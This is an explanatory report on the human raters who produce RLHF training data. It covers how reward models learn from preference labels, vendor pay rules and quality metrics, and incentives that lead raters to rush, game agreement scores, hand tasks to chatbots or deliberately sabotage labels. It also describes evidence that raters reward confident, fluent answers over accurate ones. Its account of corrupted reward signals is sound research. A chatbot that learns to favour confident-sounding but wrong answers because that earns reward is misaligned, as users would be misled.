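# How Human Raters Game the Metrics of AI Training Work, and What It Does to Reward Models

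## How does paid human feedback become a training signal?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay large numbers of people to write, compare and grade answers, and they train their models on the results. The industry calls these people annotators, labelers, AI trainers or crowdworkers. This report uses "rater" for anyone paid to produce or judge training data.

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from a British campaign group, describes three stages in training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous unlabeled collection, typically gathered from the web. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples that people have written or labeled. In the third, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters judge the model's own answers, and the developer uses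 those judgments to push the model toward the kind of answer the raters preferred.

Developers need human feedback because text prediction trains a model to write fluently but not to favor a helpful reply over a plausible bad one. For some tasks, a program can judge the output, for example by checking whether code runs. Writing a program to judge the quality of a condolence letter is much harder, though most readers could choose the better of two.

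### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model produces two answers. Answer A says in two sentences that the rice keeps for three to four days if it went into the fridge soon after cooking. Answer B says two weeks, in five friendly paragraphs with headings and storage tips. A rater reads both under the project's instructions and picks A. The record of that choice is a preference label. Raters on some projects rank several answers at once, which produces the same kind of data, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons.

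No developer could afford to put every answer a model writes in front of a person. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It is usually a language model with a modified final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

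P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the two scores, and exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices raters made. Suppose a rater chose A over B, but early in training the model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.7. The formula then gives the rater's choice a probability of only 38%. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 0.97. The training procedure reduces the penalty by slightly changing the model's internal settings, which raises A's score and lowers B's. After many thousands of comparisons,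 the scores might be 1.5 for A and 0.3 for B, which raises the probability of the rater's choice to 77% and lowers the penalty to about 0.26.

The reward model uses the same internal settings to score responses to every prompt, so what it learns from one comparison also affects its scores for other prompts. The rice label fits both the rule that correct storage times beat wrong ones and the rule that short answers beat long ones. Which rule the reward model learns depends on the rest of the labels.

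The second concerns split votes. If three in four raters prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this split means the two answers are fairly close on a single scale of quality. But the same split could come from raters with different tastes, or from a few who clicked without reading, and the fitted gap would be identical because a preference label records only the choice, not the reason for it.

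With the reward model in place, the developer trains the chatbot against it. The chatbot writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the standard version the algorithm tries to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The symbol π stands for the probability that the chatbot gives that answer, and π₀ for the probability that it would have done so before this stage began. The second term is a brake, and β sets how hard it bites. Without it the chatbot could wander off into odd answers that no rater ever saw, where the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. Some developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimization, which fits the chatbot to the preference labels without a separate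 reward model, but it normally rests on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

People read almost none of the answers that the reward model scores at this stage. The rater's comparison of two answers about rice now slightly influences replies on unrelated subjects, such as tenancy law and toothache.

### What else raters produce

Preference labels are the classic product of this work, but raters also write example answers for the chatbot to imitate, prompts that current models fail on, and the steps an expert would take to reach an answer. Some work directly for developers and have more varied duties. One of the four journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* spent six months at xAI correcting transcripts across accents, flagging unnatural phrasing and tracing how the chatbot Grok had arrived at made-up facts. Another labeled AI-generated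 videos for Meta, checking them for visual errors and inappropriate content.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the chief executive of the data company Mercor compared it to the guide an English professor might write for marking essays. For the rice question, a rubric might award four points for the right time limit and two for advice to chill the rice promptly, and subtract three for any invented fact. A person or a language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the total can replace the reward model's score in training. Rubrics suit work that has many requirements and no single right answer. According to Fortune (2026), raters at Mercor use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief.

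*Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) describes how raters' rubrics both teach models and evaluate their responses. Like a reward model, one rubric can grade thousands of answers, so a careless criterion misgrades all of them in the same way.

Raters also review other raters' work and accept it, correct it or send it back. In 2026, expert-written rubrics and the reviews of them appear to be the most important product of rating work for professional tasks such as law, finance and medicine. Ratings of ordinary chats still shape much of a chatbot's tone and manner. This ranking is based on what companies recruit for and what raters say they do, because developers seldom explain how much each kind of data contributes to a model.

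### Inside one project

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, gives the fullest recent picture of chat rating at OpenAI. It draws on instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and the rating system itself. Hundreds of raters each pick tasks from a dashboard. For each task, the rater reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses. Raters do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past conversations.

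Under one guide, responses should reflect the user's intent, help accurately, and read as clear, natural and "appropriately warm". In practice, raters give much of their attention to tone and style. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), relaying the same investigation, lists the faults raters look for: stock AI phrasing, condescension, emojis, flattery, and any claim by the chatbot to have a human life. Raters flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. One rater called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted one another.

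A preference label or rating is therefore a judgment made under instructions. On a project with Lily's rules, a rater who did not know how long rice keeps could follow every instruction and still rate answer B above answer A.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic also has people review conversations from users who have opted in, and that Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats.

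### The supply chain and what it pays

Developers mostly buy raters' work from vendors, companies that recruit and manage the raters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the vendors serving customers such as OpenAI and Meta. A separate firm may recruit raters for the vendor. Crossing Hurdles, for example, recruited people for Project Lily, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

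A reviewer, usually another contractor, checks the rater's work and watches for signs that a language model wrote it, which is grounds for dismissal. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on documents written for reviewers and interviews with three people who worked on OpenAI projects, two of them through Mercor. A single label may therefore involve a developer's specification, a vendor's project manager, a rater and a reviewer before it reaches the developer as data. The rater may never learn who the customer is. Privacy International describes Kenyan raters on Remotasks who did not know that the platform belonged to the vendor Scale AI, and some who did not know what their labels were for.

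An OpenAI project can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to one of the internal documents that Cox obtained. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (August 2026). In January, Fortune had put the daily total at about $2 million.

Pay varies enormously. The Mercor postings that Fortune looked at ran from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and the company gave its average as $86. By October, PYMNTS_PLACEHOLDER

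PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Project Lily paid more than $50. At the low end, Privacy International reports that in about 2023 and 2024, raters in the United States earned $10 to $25 an hour and Kenyans doing the same type of work earned as little as $2.

High hourly rates do not provide steady incomes. Mercor's August figures work out at roughly $133 per contractor per day, or about an hour and a half of paid work at $86 an hour. Some contractors surely work full weeks while many get almost no work. A screenwriter whose account Longreads excerpted lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, each time abruptly.

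### How vendors measure raters

A vendor sells judgment, and judgment is expensive to inspect. Checking every label properly would take a second expert as good as the first. Vendors therefore rely on cheaper measures, usually several at once:

- Pay per task secures volume, because the vendor pays only for finished work. One of the Reuters Institute's journalists worked this way for Invisible Technologies: the more tasks she completed, the more she could earn.
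- Pay per hour protects care, because a rater gains nothing directly by rushing.
- A throughput target, meaning a required number of tasks per hour or a time limit per task, keeps costs and delivery dates predictable.
- A gold question is a task whose answer the vendor already knows, mixed unannounced into the work to expose raters who are not reading or lack the skill.
- An agreement score is the share of a rater's labels that match those of other raters, a reviewer or a majority, and it stands in for accuracy where nobody has an answer key.
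- A reviewer's grade brings in a second human judgment, to catch faults that automatic checks miss.
- Activity tracking, by software on the rater's computer, confirms that the hours on the bill were hours of work.

These measures can determine access to work as well as pay. According to Privacy International, raters in Venezuela and Colombia described strict timers, and a task they didn't finish in time went back into the pool for someone else. On some platforms, an algorithm also uses performance figures to decide who may claim a task, so a rater with a poor score can lose future income.

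Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. An agreement score may track good judgment quite well when raters don't know about it, but much less well when their income depends on it.

### Error, disagreement, low effort, gaming and sabotage

Suppose the record for the rice question shows that a rater chose B, the long answer with the wrong time limit. This could have happened in at least five ways.

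She may have made an honest error, reading both answers carefully but believing that rice keeps for two weeks. Or she may have noticed the mistake and still judged B better overall for its warmth and detail, while an equally careful colleague put accuracy first. Conflicting instructions will make such honest disagreement more common.

Low effort means giving a task less attention than it needs. A contractor who had trained models for various AI companies told Cox of sometimes giving "zero attention to the results" and choosing at random. The contractor also described deliberately picking the worst output to damage the models, but doubted that this sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating.

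Gaming is raising one's pay or score in ways that do not improve the judgment being bought, or that make it worse. A rater games the rice question if she thinks A is better but picks B because she has noticed that most raters choose the longer answer, and matching them will raise her agreement score. She may have read both answers in full. Unlike the saboteur, she is trying to keep her job, not to make the model worse.

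The line between low effort and gaming depends on how raters are paid. A bored rater paid by the hour earns nothing extra by clicking at random, but a rater paid per task who does so to get through twice as many tasks is gaming the count. So is one who secretly hands the tasks to a language model to finish sooner. Better instructions or training might correct the honest mistake about rice, but they would do little for the rater who knew the right answer and had a reason to choose the other one.

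## Why do shortcuts pay?

Judging two long answers properly takes time, but little of a rater's pay depends on whether they spend that time. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (here the vendor) buys work from another but cannot fully see how well it is done.

### Measured speed and unmeasured judgment

Early versions of the theory treated a job as a single activity. A bonus for output drew more effort, and its main drawback was that it made the worker's income risky. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considered two activities that compete for the worker's attention. In one example, a teacher paid according to her pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't cover them. In another, a factory worker paid a fixed sum per item may make more items of worse quality if the firm can count them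 but can't easily judge their quality.

If a worker finds two activities equally tiring and can move time freely between them, even a small bonus for the measured one will lead her to spend all her time on it, because the unmeasured one earns nothing. With no bonus, she has no reason to favor either and will divide her time as the employer asks. This assumes, as Holmstrom and Milgrom do, that up to a point people don't mind working, so a flat wage still gets some effort out of them. Under that assumption, they prove that when a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract in their model pays a flat wage and no bonus.

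Where the two activities compete less fiercely, some bonus can still make sense. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula reduces to

bonus per unit = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra measured unit displaces. Suppose one more finished comparison is worth $3 to a vendor and one more unit of care is worth $5. If each extra comparison displaces 0.2 units of care, the best bonus is $2 per comparison. The best bonus falls to zero at 0.6 units, and beyond that the vendor would do better to charge raters for each extra comparison.

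A rating platform logs a rater's speed automatically, but the vendor learns about her judgment only when somebody checks it. Gold questions and reviews measure some of that judgment, so the flat-wage result applies only in a weaker form: the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the case for rewarding the parts that compete with it. But the same theory predicts more performance pay for people who work at home, as most chatbot raters do, because a flat wage doesn't discourage them from spending time on other things. A vendor that pays by the task gives up some care, and one that pays by the hour can't be sure raters spent the hour working.

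### How large a penalty has to be

Take a task that pays $5. Done carefully it takes 15 minutes, which comes to $20 an hour. Done badly it takes 5. The shortcut saves ten minutes, worth $3.33. The vendor audits 5% of tasks, and an audit catches the shortcut 60% of the time, so the rater runs a 3% risk on each task. The shortcut pays unless

cost of getting caught > $3.33 / (0.05 × 0.60) ≈ $111

A rater who always takes the shortcut completes an average of about 33 tasks before an audit catches her, and by then she has saved $111 worth of time. Using that time to take more shortcuts doesn't change the threshold, because each one adds its own gain and its own risk.

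Withholding the pay for one bad task costs her $5. The other $106 has to come out of her future income, where she loses only the difference between what this job pays and what her next best option pays. If she could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, this project pays her $5 an hour more, so she would have to lose more than 21 hours of work on it to lose $106.

Whether she has 21 hours to lose depends on how long the project lasts. At 20 hours a week, the project is worth an extra $100 a week to her. If it has a 5% chance of closing each week, she can expect 19 more weeks, so losing her place would cost her about $1,900, far more than she could gain from the shortcut. If the chance is 50%, she can expect only one more week, worth $100, and the shortcut pays. When she gets only five hours a week, a 20% weekly chance of closure is enough to make the shortcut pay. If the vendor announced a closing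 date, raters would have little to lose by being careless in the last few days. If the project can close without notice, they have a weaker incentive to be careless, but they have it for the whole project.

Raters have good reason to expect such closures. The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a freelance editor's first-person account, describes work that vanished within days of assurances that it would last a few weeks. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a summary of a Business Insider report, says Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, which had more than 5,000 workers at its peak. Several contractors had recently heard that it would run to the end of the year. Mercor offered them a new project at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Its spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details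 were wrong. Ettinger's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors* reports that Scale AI dropped over 1,000 contractors one Monday, some while they were typing. The company cited a "shift in business strategy" and said the cut did not affect its full-time staff.

A penalty also deters shortcuts less if it falls on careful raters too. If careful work carries a 1% risk of a wrongful ban, the shortcut adds only two percentage points of risk, and a ban has to cost the rater more than $167 to deter it. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Business Insider found Scale AI files that labeled some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". When other raters see mistaken bans, they learn that careful work offers little protection.

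Higher pay for experts increases both the gain from a shortcut and the loss from being caught. At the $400 an hour that PYMNTS found recruiters advertising to attorneys, ten minutes are worth $67 and the threshold is about $2,200. An attorney has more income to lose than a student does, but if she can fall back on a legal practice, only the difference between the two incomes deters her.

### What each pay rule rewards

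How raters cut corners depends on how the vendor pays them. Per-task pay rewards rushing, while hourly pay rewards inflating their hours, for example by leaving a task open during lunch.

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, compared three pay rules in a 2013 experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small sums. Workers marked short dips in graphs of stars' brightness, which can mean that a planet is passing in front of the star. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to the pay rules, none of which depended on accuracy, and set the rates to yield roughly $5 an hour under each.

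| Pay rule | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0331 per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66% | 45% | 10% |
| $0.08 per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| $0.0197 per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 64% | 49% | 10% |

Each group did more of what it was paid for. Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips, especially on the hardest graphs. Workers paid per minute took over 60% longer per graph and were the most accurate, but they were also idle more. Workers paid per mark made the most marks and were wrong more often. In a pilot that paid more per mark, some workers earned over $30 an hour.

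The effects are modest, partly because the researchers had blocked the crudest ways to cheat. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on a graph, could make no more than eight marks on it, and lost the task after three idle minutes. Mao and colleagues suggest that workers paid for each dip they mark may also "see" more dips in a noisy graph without meaning to cheat. Many workers stopped early because they worried about the quality of their work, out of conscientiousness or for fear that a rejection would spoil their record.

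Newer pay rules are more complicated. By the end of the Spinoff editor's time on the platform, many projects paid $25 an hour for a set number of minutes, then about $14 an hour for a further period, and then timed out. Suppose the full rate lasts 60 minutes and the lower one another 30. A careful rater who spends 80 minutes on a task that needs them earns $3.67 less than if she had spent the last 20 on a new task at the full rate. That loss is slightly more than the saving in the audit example. But if the task needs only 40 minutes and no other is waiting, she can earn another $8.33 by keeping it open for the full hour. The rule therefore gives raters a reason to spend about 60 minutes on both hard and easy tasks.

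The platform also kept a speed score, which made padding risky. A team leader reluctantly told the editor that the quality was high but the speed looked bad, and that raters were not supposed to use all the available time. The editor never learned what the target was. Some colleagues spent unpaid time finding images for their tasks before starting the clock. This protects quality but makes tasks look shorter than they are, which presumably helps the company justify tight limits.

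The incentive to enter whatever the form will accept is strongest just before time runs out. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews, mostly with people who rate for Scale AI's platform Outlier or its competitors. On some projects, raters who exceeded the final time limit earned nothing. A teacher with a doctorate spent two hours on a document in which the system had flagged two problems. She fixed one, could not find the other, and lost the pay for the whole task. In the example above, a rater who submits one minute after the 90-minute limit loses the full $32.

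### Does higher pay buy better work?

Even if workers take shortcuts because tasks pay so little, a higher rate may not improve their work. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, published in 2009, Mason and Watts found that workers did more tasks when the rate per task was higher, but did not do them better. They attributed this to anchoring, in which better-paid workers also came to think their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated than the others. But a quota, which paid workers only after they had finished a bundle of tasks, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

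Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that money could improve quality under the right conditions. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 inserted typos. Everyone earned 50 cents as base pay. One group could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, and its members found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. A group that received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more, but cost $1.50 per worker in total, compared with about $0.97 for the group with the conditional bonus.

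Ho and colleagues think that money offered without conditions improved proofreading because workers still believed their pay depended on the quality of their work. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject poor work, in which case the worker loses the payment and her approval rating falls. The more a task pays, the more she loses if her work is rejected. To test this explanation, the researchers promised some workers that they would receive the base payment if they found a single typo. Without a bonus, those workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers who had no such promise. This could also explain why Mason and Watts got a different result, since their instructions may have told workers what they had to do to get paid, giving them less reason to fear rejection.

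In the audit example, then, the risk a rater perceives matters more than the true 3%. Raters may work more carefully than the audits warrant while they are new and nervous, and less carefully once they have shared their experiences with each other.

The size and terms of the bonus mattered too. A five-cent bonus had almost no effect, while workers found about 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar. When earning the bonus required finding every typo that others had found, the gain largely disappeared, perhaps because some workers gave up.

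Bonuses didn't improve accuracy on two other tasks. On handwriting, workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right, so there was little left to improve. On recordings of speakers with heavy accents, workers without a bonus got only 75% of the words right, but the bonus still didn't help, and workers who spent longer did no better. Trying harder doesn't help a rater who can't make out a word or doesn't understand a drug interaction.

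Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes an earlier study by John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw, which compared 14 kinds of financial and social incentive. Workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the two best schemes each raised that by almost half an answer. One docked workers whose answers disagreed with other people's. The other, Bayesian truth serum, favors answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Appeals to social motives had no measurable effect. Most of the financial schemes also did little, possibly because the bonuses were only three cents on a base of 30.

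Pay cuts may do more harm than low pay. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) in which the quality of work rose when workers' pay rose partway through a session and fell when it was cut. The Spinoff editor's rate dropped from $40 an hour to $25 in steps of $5.

The best-known result in favor of piece rates comes from the American company Safelite, where productivity rose by 44% when windshield installers switched from hourly wages to pay per windshield, as the economist Edward Lazear reported in 2000. Safelite also had a policy that discouraged careless work, and customers brought their cars back when badly fitted windshields leaked. Raters don't get their careless preference labels back, because each label goes into a training set with thousands of others.

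All the crowdwork experiments used small tasks that paid cents or a few dollars, and none used preference labels. They measured how hard a given group tried, not who took the work. A vendor that offers $150 an hour instead of $15 may get better judgments because it attracts people who know the subject, even if nobody tries any harder.

### The trade in verified accounts

Losing her account is the penalty that matters most to a rater, assuming she can't easily get another. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade on Facebook and WhatsApp in accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier pays according to the rater's country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. Some sellers offer an account outright, while some registered owners let someone else do the work and take a share of the pay. A residential proxy, a service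 that routes internet traffic through an ordinary home, makes the worker appear to be in the right country.

Posing as a Spanish resident, the reporters met a man with a Kenyan phone number who offered to open an Outlier account in their name. He said he got ten accounts a day ready for work this way. They stopped when the platform asked for photo identification, so they did not learn whether the account would have passed. They then tried to buy one for $70. The seller took the $70 and then another $30, demanded $50 more, and never handed over an account. When they advertised for someone to work on an account in return for 40% of the earnings, six people in Kenya responded. One said a Canadian account owner was giving him 50%. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

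If a rater can replace a lost account for $70 or $100, losing it costs less than $111. But the sellers had reason to exaggerate, one of them was clearly a swindler, and the 40 blocked accounts suggest that Outlier catches many such accounts. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. It did not answer directly when they asked whether it could be certain who was doing the work.

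People using borrowed accounts can still produce careful labels. Someone in Kenya who keeps half of a $35 hourly rate earns $17.50 an hour, against the $2 that Privacy International reported for some raters there, and has a lot to lose. The man with the Canadian account said that poor work got accounts suspended. But the trade in accounts means that a rater's record may belong to someone other than the person doing the work, so a developer that asks for native speakers or chemistry graduates can't tell whether it got them.

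Stricter identity checks also have drawbacks. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Outlier in four European countries in October 2026, over its tracking of workers and its biometric checks. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

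### What reviewers and vendors gain

The 60% catch rate in the audit example depends on a reviewer, usually another contractor, who also has an incentive to take shortcuts. Rejecting a task takes more work than accepting it, because she has to write feedback and perhaps argue her case instead of just clicking a button. If her pay or standing depends on how many tasks she clears, careful checking can hurt her, and she will seldom be held responsible for a bad label she accepts. If reviewers accept half of the shortcuts they would otherwise have caught, the catch rate falls to 30% and the necessary penalty doubles to $222. Vendors rarely disclose how they pay reviewers, so how often this happens is unknown.

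A vendor has financial reasons both to catch fraud and to ignore it. Suppose it pays a rater $5 for a task and sells the result for $8. If it throws out a bad result after paying for it and buys a replacement, it loses $2 on the sale. If it delivers the bad result and the customer doesn't notice, it makes $3. Catching the fraud therefore costs it $5, plus the reviewer's time. But a vendor that delivers bad work also risks losing a contract worth millions, which is a strong deterrent if the developer checks what it buys. Vendors do enforce their rules when they confirm a violation, but the weak point is how much effort they put into confirming one. Mercor told Cox that it removes an expert from a project as soon as it confirms that the expert used AI on a task.

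The best-documented failure is at Scale AI. In June 2025 Sam Blum of Inc. magazine reported on internal documents from Bulba Experts, a program in which supposed specialists produced training data for Google. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) describes the report in detail. The documents cover eleven months between March 2023 and April 2024 and describe contributors who submitted "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Memos told staff to refuse or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect AI-written text.

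The more damaging claims come from former workers. One said that many spammers still got paid and that the company "just hired everybody who could breathe". A former manager who oversaw the review of contributors' work said that nobody verified the degrees customers had asked for, and that there were too few people to track down the spammers. The manager also said that the team that assigned contributors to projects once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Some spammers whom Scale AI removed came back by disguising their location.

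Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies. Its spokesperson said the documents show that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The memos partly support this, since a company content to sell spam probably wouldn't have written them, but they don't show how much spam reached customers. Landymore wonders whether some of it explains the errors in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence. Google stopped working with Scale AI in 2025, but only after Meta bought a 49% stake in the company, so its departure is weak evidence that vendors lose customers over poor data.

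The sociologist Antonio Casilli thinks the problem goes beyond weak policing. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, on his site casilli.fr, he argues that Scale AI recruited highly educated people partly to impress investors. He cites a year-long investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of well-qualified recruits sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. If he is right, Scale AI was gaming a metric too, because it could advertise how many experts it had recruited while investors and customers had no easy way to see who had judged the answers.

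## What does time pressure do to labels?

Even a qualified rater needs time to apply their expertise, and the vendor often decides how much they get. Some of the shortest recorded limits come from work for Google. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a 2023 Bloomberg report that people checking answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. They had to compare Bard's statements with the sources behind them, and Google warned in its instructions that the two might often disagree.

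### The limits raters describe

GlobalLogic supplies raters for Google's Gemini chatbot. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

The most detailed account of their conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July of that year, the researchers surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks.

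Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because they lacked time, and 33% did so every week. Only 14% thought their employer had made its performance metrics completely clear, which means many raters can't know what pace would count as too slow.

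One rater at Digitive, a subcontractor of GlobalLogic, checks facts all day with five minutes for each task, which would come to 96 tasks in eight hours. Another Digitive contractor called the target "the almighty driver", especially during layoffs. A rater at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to review a YouTube video that might last three hours. If he takes ten minutes, he gets paid for five, which would leave him with $7.50 an hour at the survey's median wage of $15. A former Outlier rater worked on projects that gave her two hours to make a model fail and paid nothing if it didn't. Those terms give a rater a reason to call something a failure as the two hours run out.

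Workers know what time limits they work under, and people at several vendors describe similar ones, so there is little reason to doubt that such limits are common enough to matter. The percentages are much less reliable. A union circulated the survey and has an interest in the result, and the people who answered may be unhappier than other raters. Nobody checked their labels either, so we can't tell whether raters who found five minutes too short chose any worse than those who were content with it. The contented raters may have been missing errors without knowing it.

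### What a hurried rater leaves out

Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare the two answers about cooked rice, but the task needs six: a minute and a half to read both answers, two minutes to look up the safe storage time, and two and a half to weigh the answers and write a reason.

Looking up the storage time is the easiest step to skip, because a reviewer sees a choice and a sensible-sounding reason whether or not the rater did it. A rater who skips it has to go by how sure each answer sounds, and a firm "two weeks" sounds just as sure as a firm "three to four days".

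If the time limit falls to two minutes, a rater can't read both answers properly and has to judge them by length, headings and apparent completeness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators of chatbot answers sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which also made errors harder for them to notice. Labels made this way contain systematic error, which a reward model can learn as if it were a preference.

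Raters may also choose whichever verdict takes less work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Half of them, chosen at random, had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. That group marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more real errors. The effect was small, and overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also marked fewer correct figures as wrong. A rating form that requires an explanation for a bad grade but not for a good one gives raters the same incentive.

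Skipping a hard task is often the honest thing to do, because it leaves the task for someone who can judge it. But the people who don't skip may include both experts and raters who haven't noticed that the question is hard. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized answers if they lacked the expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under the newer policy, a rater who can't follow an answer about immunology can still judge its tone and layout, and her label goes into the same dataset as an immunologist's.

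The fastest way to finish, short of guessing, is to give the whole task to a language model.

### Random choices and sabotage

The contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random, and sometimes picking the worst one on purpose, also described feeling guilty at first about doing this kind of work. Time pressure can explain the random choices, because they let a rater skip every step of the evaluation. Deliberately picking the worst answer needs another explanation, such as hostility to the product, because the rater has to read the answers to find the worst one, which takes about as long as judging them honestly.

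Random raters and saboteurs also do different amounts of damage. Suppose three in four careful raters prefer answer A, which again means a score gap of 1.10. If a fifth of all labels are random, A's share falls to 70% and the gap to 0.85. If a fifth instead come from saboteurs who reverse what a careful rater would have chosen, the share falls to 65% and the gap to 0.62. Saboteurs are also easier to catch, at least if they don't recognize gold questions, because they get every one wrong, while a rater choosing at random between two options is right half the time.

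The contractor doubts that sabotage makes much difference, and is right about a single saboteur. One among 300 raters with equal workloads would lower A's share from 75% to 74.8%. We don't know how many raters do the same, and one anonymous interview isn't enough to find out.

### Confident answers and the errors they hide

Raters can miss errors even when paying attention. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error, while another group scored the same texts for quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it far less.

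In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with no instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Across all the answers, assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match.

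Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers but not the time raters had, so they didn't test time pressure. Their raters were attentive, and in the first experiment they marked down decoys (answers written for a different prompt) more than 97% of the time. Nearly all of them would have passed a vendor's attention check, and those who trusted a confident answer made an honest mistake. Time pressure seems likely to make this mistake more common, since a rater who has no time to check a fact has little to go on besides how confident the answer sounds.

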